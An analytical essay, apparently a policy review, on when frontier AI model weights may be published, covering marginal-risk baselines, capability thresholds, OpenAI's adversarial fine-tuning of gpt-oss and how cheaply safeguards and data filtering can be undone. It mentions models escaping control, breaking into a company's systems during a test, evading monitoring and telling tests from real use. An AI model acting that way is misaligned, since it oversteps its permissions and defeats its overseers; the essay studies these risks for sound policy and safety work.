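Developers do not always say which baseline they are using. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds them inconsistent on whether the baseline includes existing AI models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds human performance and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. A company that uses its own previous model can raise its baseline with every release, making each increase in risk look small.

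The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents the choice of baseline as a trade-off in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A baseline fixed at a past date is clear and consistent, but it may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this problem but lets total risk rise without limit.

### Ten small steps

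Suppose the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100, in arbitrary units, and each of ten successive releases raises the current risk by 10%.

| Releases so far | Risk | Rise caused by the latest release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the level before them, the risk ends up at about 2.6 times its original level, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 10%. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even if each release seems acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the story of the frog that does not notice the water heating up.

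The percentages also don't show how much each release adds, which rises from 10 units for the first to almost 24 for the tenth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

A fixed limit would prevent the build-up of risk that step-by-step comparisons allow. If a government or a group of developers had agreed that the risk must not rise more than 50% above its starting level, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would not. The developer of the fifth model might call this unfair, since its model adds the same 10% as the others, but a limit on total risk can rule out a release that adds no more than earlier ones did. Developers therefore need to compare the risk after a release with the risk from existing models, to find out what the release adds,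 and with the risk at a fixed date, to find out whether the total stays within the limit.

Because the baseline moves with each release, past mistakes can make later releases look safer. By 2024, for example, open image models had already made it easy to produce sexual images of real people. An analyst who compared another equally capable model with those would therefore find little added risk. That estimate may be correct for the new model, but it doesn't show that the earlier releases were harmless.

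### Defenders' gains

People who favour open models reply that the table leaves out the help each release gives defenders, and that a fair calculation has to subtract it. Kapoor and colleagues include defence in their method, and Tse and colleagues argue that publishing weights lets people adapt defences to local needs and respond faster, without depending on a few companies. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate the July attack.

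If each release also lets defenders cut the remaining risk by 5%, ten releases raise it to about 155 instead of 259. If they cut it by 10% each time, the risk ends at about 90, slightly lower than it began. The break-even point is about 9%, so the argument depends on how much each release helps defenders, and nobody has measured that well enough to know whether it reaches 9%. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of most measures for protecting society against AI.

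The gains also differ between fields. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped stop an attempt to exploit one in 2025. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Better protection for computer networks does not make up for a higher chance of a pandemic, so a developer cannot combine the two into one reassuring total.

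Defenders' gains should count in favour of opening a model only if they depend on opening it. Google used its agent without giving attackers the weights. If a developer could give hospitals and software companies the same help through structured access, the case for publication should count only the gains to those who could not get such access or could not rely on it.

### "Others will release it anyway"

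Marginal risk is most often used to argue that a developer may as well publish a model because somebody else will. According to GovAI, some companies have begun to include a similar provision in their safety policies, allowing themselves to weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors, and lowers the company's score for how it defines acceptable risk.

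The blog post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the idea of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory that experiments on viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This would be unacceptable even if other laboratories were just as careless.

This is a good objection to a common misuse of "marginal risk", but not to the concept itself. Each extra laboratory creates a new chance of an accident. Even with nine others already operating, a tenth adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk a month, so a correct calculation of marginal risk would count against the tenth laboratory. Open models are different because they partly duplicate one another, so attackers who already have one capable model gain less from the next.

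The discussion under the same post raises a harder case, in which three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and if one stops, it falls only to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore about 3 percentage points, although together they make disaster almost certain. Marginal risk correctly describes how little one developer can achieve by stopping alone, but it is a poor guide to what all three should agree to do.

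The claim that others will publish a similar model is strongest when an equally capable one can already be downloaded, because testers can compare the two and the developer does not need to predict anything. If the other model does not exist yet, the claim is a forecast that the developer's own behaviour may help make true. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk expected from competitors' future models, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

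This can happen even to developers who care about the harm. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. Publishing either model brings benefits worth 10, but the first to be published does damage worth 50, and the second adds no further damage. For each developer, publishing produces a net gain of 10 if the other also publishes and a net loss of 40 if the other does not, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the other will publish is above 80%.

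If both developers think the other is unlikely to publish, neither publishes and there is no damage. If both think the chance is 90%, both publish, producing benefits of 20 and damage of 50, even though each predicted the other's behaviour correctly. The more dangerous the models are, the more certain a developer should have to be that the other will publish. If the damage is 500 instead of 50, the required chance rises from 80% to 98%.

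The short lag between closed and open models makes the forecast plausible in general, but it is weak evidence about a particular model. A trend in overall ability does not show that the next open model will be equally good at virology. The trend also reflects past decisions to publish, and developers or governments could decide differently in future, as Beijing might through its proposed export controls. Publishing a model can also help a rival release its own sooner, because the rival can build on the weights.

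A developer making this argument should therefore have to name the rival model it expects, say when it expects the release, and explain why that release does not depend on its own. It should also show that the two models are about equally dangerous after hostile fine-tuning, and that the people it worries about could obtain and run the rival. If the rival is due in six months, the developer is still responsible for the harm its own model does in the meantime.

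## Dangerous capability and durable safeguards as conditions for opening a model

Most proposals for when a developer may open a powerful model set one of two conditions. One is that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, even after someone modifies it. The other is that the model's safeguards still block dangerous uses after modification. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) allows for both conditions by proposing that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety and on the risk in context.

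Either condition would be enough for any given danger. A model that cannot help someone make a virus does not need to refuse, and one that has the knowledge would not share it if nobody could remove its refusals. Developers have so far relied mostly on the capability condition, because nobody has yet shown a safeguard that a skilled attacker cannot remove cheaply.

Companies usually state the capability condition as a threshold. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, most company policies are if-then commitments, in which the company adds specified safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in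 July 2025 and still released it, because it could put filters and monitoring around the model. A developer that opens an equally capable model cannot make anyone keep such filters.

### Why an open model may need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one. A company that hosts a model can reduce some of the risk by monitoring its users, but the developer of an open model can't exclude dangerous users or stop them from training the model further. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows as models get larger.

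A developer should avoid counting this difference twice. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 50 on some test, and hostile fine-tuning can add up to 15 points. A developer that tests only the released version should set its threshold at 35. If it fine-tunes the model itself and tests the result, the score already includes the gain from fine-tuning, so it needs to lower the threshold of 50 only to allow for the lack of monitoring and for anything its testers missed. Tse and colleagues recommend both lower thresholds and worst-case testing, so a developer that follows them should state which version of the model its threshold applies to.

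The argument for giving closed models a more lenient threshold also assumes that their controls work. Tse and colleagues concede that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Where that is possible, the closed model deserves a lower threshold too. Tse and colleagues also suggest that users of open models may spot threats together, which could allow developers to raise thresholds over time, though only for later models.

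### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It applies only to open-weight models close to the frontier in a field where they could do serious harm. They adapted it from a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Many of the procedures in that earlier framework assume the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues kept its "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions.

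To judge how close a model is to those lines, the developer considers four dimensions. One is the deployment environment, meaning where the model will run and who will oversee it. The developer of a closed model largely decides both, but an open model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private home, under any country's laws.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. These groups can help one another. For example, if a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model, an ordinary user can download it without understanding how the team did it.

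Enabling capability is what the model can do. The developer of an open model should measure the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it, with particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, which an attack cannot succeed without. The last dimension is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which makes a model's advice on building a virus less useful.

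The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first exceeds the second. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to open this year but acceptable in three years, once defences have improved.

Tse and colleagues do not settle which country's resilience counts. Publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country at once, and screening DNA orders in one country offers little protection if a supplier in another does not screen them. For harms that cross borders, such as epidemics, a developer should probably consider the resilience of the least resilient country rather than its own.

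The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation, basic safety practices and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take precautions | Release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, allow approved uses, or offer it through an API while considering publication |
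| Red | The model crosses a red line in some field | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

A developer may discover that a model belongs in the red zone only after publishing it. Tse and colleagues say that others then have to limit the damage.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply, because the precautions that make a yellow model tolerable mostly stop working once its weights are public. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 after a period of restricted access, so it clearly treats staged release as a route to publication. But a yellow model should have to meet the green standard by the time it is published, including the standard for modified versions. If neither the model nor society's defences have changed by then, staged release has only delayed the danger.

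### Judgement instead of a number

Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four dimensions together rather than testing each one separately. The framework sets no numerical threshold.

A single test score can be a misleading measure of dangerous capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score about 25%. A threshold of 40% on that test would have blocked a model that always chose the longest answer, even if it knew no biology.

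But a holistic judgement also makes it easy for a company to reach the conclusion it wants. When METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal the thresholds or its reasoning for them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had run its tests, but not whether the results should have led to a different decision.

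METR suggests that developers show their thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them, and update the thresholds when better tests appear. This would answer most of the objections to numerical thresholds, because a developer would only have to commit to a score before seeing the results, not claim that it suits every model forever. Tse and colleagues are right that no universal number exists, but outsiders can check very little when a developer relies on holistic judgement alone.

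### Leaving out loss of control

The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues omit it because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this danger greater than keeping them closed would. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. But the red lines they adopted include loss of control, so a developer might have to stop a release because of a danger that the framework gives little help in assessing.

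The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some support for their position. OpenAI had kept the models that broke in closed, and this did not prevent the attack. However, it could deactivate its prototype afterwards, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published. Publishing a model therefore makes an escape from control harder to end, even if it does not make one more likely.

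The lack of evidence for loss of control is also not very reassuring, because few open models have been capable enough to cause such an incident and, as Tse and colleagues stress, developers cannot see what happens to published weights. Without waiting for misuse incidents, they argue that misuse thresholds should be lower for open models because monitoring is lost and the range of attackers is wider. Similar reasoning would apply to loss of control. Omitting it fairly reflects what researchers have observed so far, but is a weak basis for decisions that nobody can reverse. Developers should at least test whether a model can evade monitoring or resist shutdown before they publish it.

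### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In a worst-case evaluation, testers modify a model as a capable adversary would and then measure what it can do. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss before OpenAI released it openly. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its performance on general tests held up. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They did not publish either version.

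The biology comparison included o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss approached or surpassed human experts on some tests and fell short of them on others.

| Test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Modified gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | Within five points | About equal to Kimi K2 |
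| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | About equal to all three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Below | Clearly better than all three |

Extra training helped much less with hacking. The model practised on 264 challenges, but its score on harder, professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

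OpenAI decided to publish the gpt-oss weights partly because the paper found that they added little to existing open models, though the paper did not make a final judgement about risk. The paper's conclusion about hacking was true of models in August 2025, but it should not reassure anyone about later ones. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems during a test.

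The study probably missed some of what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

As an outside reviewer, METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six urgent ones. The review led OpenAI, for example, to correct a test on laboratory errors that had overestimated the models' performance, and to retest all the models.

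But METR's review had a narrow scope. It did not assess whether opening the model was a good idea, and OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The review is useful evidence that the tests were competent, but it is not an independent endorsement of the release.

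### A model that passes until someone modifies it

Suppose a developer has promised to open a model only if it scores below experts on the long-answer test on biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss would pass with a score of zero, but the modified version would fail because it scores above the expert baseline of about 20%.

The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. Refusal is also one of the easiest behaviors for an attacker to change. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded that the model was harmless in this respect.

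After the second result, the developer might still argue for opening the model because the modified version remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. If an attack cannot succeed without that skill, a high score for written answers matters less. This argument fails if the attacker can recruit someone who has the skill or get it from another model. The developer could also argue that attackers would gain little they did not already have, since the three existing open models did about as well on the long answers.

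Both grounds applied to gpt-oss in 2025, and opening it was a defensible decision. If the modified version had also beaten experts at finding laboratory errors, and no existing open model had come close, the developer should have kept the weights closed and perhaps offered the model as a monitored service. The unmodified model would give the same refusals in both cases, so testing it alone could not distinguish between them.

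### Which attacker the test assumes

A worst-case evaluation has to assume a particular attacker, and most developers describe theirs poorly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* examines the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, an AI company, gave an unusually precise description of a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Other policies mentioned "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without explaining the terms. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either hacking or weapons of mass destruction, the two fields examined. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, had disclosed almost nothing of this kind.

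The proposed remedy is to describe every attacker, before testing starts, by the same six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Medical researchers similarly register trial plans in advance, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results later.

A model that is nearly useless to one attacker may be dangerous in the hands of another who can make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

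In a trial published in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, novices who could use several leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as those who had only internet search. The earlier comparisons with the internet found much smaller effects. Because the trial tested only novices' answers to questions, it does not show how much a trained virologist would gain, or whether the novices could have done the laboratory work.

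The person who modifies an open model may not be the one who misuses it, so a developer should describe two parties rather than a single attacker: the most capable group likely to modify and share the model, and the least capable person who could do harm with the result. A wealthy group could spend a million dollars on further training and publish the result for people with no money or skill. The group may not intend harm. For example, METR notes that OpenAI's study did not consider a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then releases the new weights.

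### How durable today's safeguards are

If a developer cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can try to show that the model's safeguards will last. Researchers call this tamper resistance and measure it by how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard.

Safeguards added after the main training, such as training a model to refuse and "unlearning" (trying to remove knowledge it already has), have done badly. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that current defences of this type largely failed in tests of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack. It also reports that developers often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights), while outside testers find that the best last for only several hundred. Even users who mean no harm can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it for ordinary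 work, according to Tse and colleagues.

Filtering the training data has worked better. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch. The stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained enough terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the total. In the other version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

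O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments), more than ten times as much as the comparison safeguards, which were added after training. Training on unrelated text quickly undid some of those other safeguards but had no effect on the filtering.

Filtering stops a model from learning dangerous facts, but not from using facts that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a second safeguard after training helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied it with information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, but this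 gave no clear improvement over filtering alone.

#### What it costs to undo filtering

Three hundred million tokens is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because it is less than 0.06% of the text on which O'Brien and colleagues trained their models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 of computing time. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training material and knows how to use it.

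They also tested filtering in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text and help biologists predict how a protein will behave. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. In the largest model, the match between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by an average of 0.124, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. But most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, and predictions for the influenza family barely got worse.

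Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. The cost rose with model size, but even for the largest model it was $47 to $79. The attacker whom Wallace and colleagues imagined could afford this more than 12,000 times. A cost of $80 might deter a casual user, but only until someone publishes a restored version.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a way to make filtering last longer in *DETER*. At regular intervals during the main training, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting text on the subject they wanted to suppress, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Compared with filtering alone, this tripled the amount of further training an attacker needed in their smallest model and increased it twentyfold in their largest, which had about a billion weights. The largest model was only slightly worse at biology than the one with filtering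 alone.

Larger models would be better protected if the trend continues, but nobody has tested the method near the scale of a frontier model. The attacker still needed only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training text.

With filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed only about 0.1 million tokens of training to predict medical text as well as a model trained without a filter. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens, but they tested whether a much larger model could answer questions related to biological threats. The two results are compatible because the attackers had different goals. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain amount of training therefore means little unless the developer also says what the attacker was trying to recover.

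There is also some doubt about why filtered models resist further training. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), removing every dangerous document does not guarantee that a model will be slow to learn the subject later. Rearranging an unfiltered model's weights, without changing its answers, could make it slower to retrain than a filtered one. Part of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the weights were arranged rather than from the missing knowledge. An attacker who found an arrangement that made the model easier to retrain might need less training than O'Brien and colleagues' tests suggest.

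#### Where filtering can still help

Filtering training data is most promising for dangers that depend on rare facts. If the material an attacker needs is secret or hard to assemble, the low price of computing time understates the difficulty, because the main obstacle is finding the material. Filtering is less useful when the knowledge is easy to find on the internet, because an attacker can collect it again or give it to the model.

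Filtering training data is also unlikely to do much against hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was generally weak at long tasks. Developers are working to fix that weakness for ordinary customers, and they cannot filter out the ability to write code and use a computer without ruining the product.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous documents and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biological text had not been reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology performance. Developers should therefore measure what their filtering achieves instead of just listing it as a precaution.

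Filtering training data takes little compute and does little harm to a model's other capabilities, so developers of open models have good reason to do it. But the evidence does not yet support opening a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, so a developer still has to meet the capability condition before opening a model.

### What a passed test cannot show

Even a well-designed evaluation can show that a model is dangerous more easily than it can show that the model is safe. If testers get dangerous help from a model, they know it can provide it, but if they fail, either the model is incapable or they may have tried the wrong approach. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks as a way to put an upper limit on what an attacker could extract, but strictly speaking, such an attack establishes only a lower limit on what the model can do.

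Suppose testers try 30 attacks, chosen at random from those people might attempt after release, and every one fails. The testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one attack in ten would succeed. Their result is compatible with as many as 95 successes in 1,000 later attempts, and one success is enough to defeat the safeguards if the attacker shares it. Real testers do better than chance because they choose the attacks they think most likely to work, but they can't test attacks that nobody has invented yet.

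Developers have begun to acknowledge this limit. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that ruling out the next level of danger with current methods might soon be difficult or impossible. That month, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that no amount of investment was likely to solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

The tests also measure real harm only indirectly. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were harmless ones about skills an attacker would need, and nobody tried to make a weapon in a laboratory. A model could do well on them and still give an attacker little practical help, or do badly and still help in important ways that the questions missed. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave differently during an evaluation.

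An evaluation result also goes out of date, because after a developer publishes a model, other people may connect it to new tools, combine it with a stronger model or find better ways to train it. The developer can repeat its evaluation every year and may discover that an old model has become dangerous, but by then it can only warn people and help them prepare.

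## Time for defences before a model is opened

A model can become safer to open without changing, as Tse and colleagues recognise when they take society's resilience into account. A model that can break into hospital computers may be too dangerous to open in March but safe enough in September, if hospitals have fixed their software by then.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expected developers to soon build some models so risky that they should not be opened, "at least not initially". Those models might become safe to open later, as society grew more resilient and safety mechanisms improved.

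They had three reasons for concern. Very capable models might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. There were less risky ways to get many of the benefits of openness. Openness might also help attackers more with AI than with ordinary software. When a programmer finds a fault in ordinary open software, someone can usually fix it and users can install the fix. Faults in AI models take longer to study and are harder to fix, and attackers have no reason to install an improvement that makes a model less useful to them.

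Seger and colleagues made five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to open at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before deciding, including what others could do by modifying the model.
3. They should consider alternatives such as staged release, structured access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight.
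4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on standards for when to release each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licences or fines.

Saying that a dangerous model should not be opened initially is a weaker claim than saying it should never be opened, but it requires someone to say what will have changed by the later date. Seger and colleagues name two such changes, better safety mechanisms and stronger defences in society. Safety mechanisms have so far been disappointing, since attackers can still remove the known ones cheaply. For now, the case for opening a dangerous model later rests mostly on society's defences.

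### Why a capability spreads anyway

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner considered how long society has to build those defences. She was replying to the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. She agreed that terrorists might use advanced AI to cause mass deaths, but thought that restricting access indefinitely would fail and would threaten people's freedom.

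Her main reason is that the first model to reach some level of ability is very expensive to train, but matching it gets much cheaper every year. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government may be able to keep track of the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. It will find it much harder to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, because more people can afford to reproduce that ability each year.

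Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch only a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore recommends making the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available. To prepare for AI-assisted hacking, governments could train the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, and software companies could build the best models into their defensive products. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could require suppliers to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and fund drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers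 these ideas only as a sketch.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier so that defenders start sooner. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so.

As training gets cheaper, many organisations will be able to build a dangerous model, but it will become public only if one of them publishes it. A handful of companies currently produce the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions strongly affect when this happens. Toner accepts this and supports limited delays of open releases, but she rejects a policy that works only if nobody ever publishes such a model.

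She also admits that the buffer may be too short. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She does not apply her argument to loss of control, because people have long adapted to criminals with new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### How long the lag is now

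The open–closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The average gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

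Individual scores on the index are fairly uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 (plausible range about 148 to 159). GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 158.2 (about 155 to 166). The average is more reliable than a comparison between any two models, but a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag means little.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for hacking alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models released in February. The seven-month figure comes mainly from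 a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, from many tests combined | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
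| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The second row comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. None of the five rows covers biology, where extra time could matter most.

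AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has only a few simulated networks. Those networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune them for the tests. It also warns against assuming that open models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did poorly at exploiting software flaws, which supports that caution.

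When an open model catches up with a closed one, the ability usually becomes cheaper. A full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5. With open models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker may therefore be able to afford many more attempts with an open model.

### A worked example

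Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out on 1 January, and defenders need six months to fix the systems at risk. If open models lag closed ones by four months, an open model with the same ability appears on 1 May. Attackers can then use it for two months before the defences are ready on 1 July.

The period of exposure is *s* + *d* − *l* − *w*. Here *s* is how late the defenders start, *d* is how long their work takes, *l* is the lag, and *w* is any extra delay before the open release. If the total is zero or less, the defences are ready in time.

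| What happens | Defences ready | Open model available | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 1 July | 1 May | 2 months |
| The open model's developer waits two more months | 1 July | 1 July | None |
| Defenders get the closed model two months before its launch | 1 May | 1 May | None |
| The open model's developer waits two more weeks | 1 July | Mid-May | 1½ months |
| Defenders start two months late | 1 September | 1 May | 4 months |
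| The developer waits two months, but a rival opens an equal model on 1 June | 1 July | 1 June | 1 month |

Early access for defenders and a two-month delay both close the gap, but early access doesn't make the public wait longer for the open model, and a rival cannot undo its benefit by publishing first. However, only the developer of the closed model can provide early access. A company about to open a model that only matches an existing closed one can give defenders a cheaper tool, but it cannot recover the preparation time they have lost since the ability first appeared.

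Defences are rarely finished on a single day. Suppose owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. Of every 100 systems, 25 are still vulnerable after four months, about 12 after six months and about 6 after eight. Delaying a model's release from month four to month six therefore protects about 12 more systems, while delaying it another two months protects only about 6 more. Somebody has to decide how many vulnerable systems are acceptable, because the last one might never be fixed.

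A short delay helps much less in biology. If vaccines and disease monitoring need two years and the lag is four months, exposure lasts 20 months, and a two-month delay reduces it only to 18. To avoid this exposure, the developer and everyone else with a similar model would have to hold their models back for most of two years. For such a danger, a short delay is a poor substitute for establishing that the model lacks the ability.

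### Staged release, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

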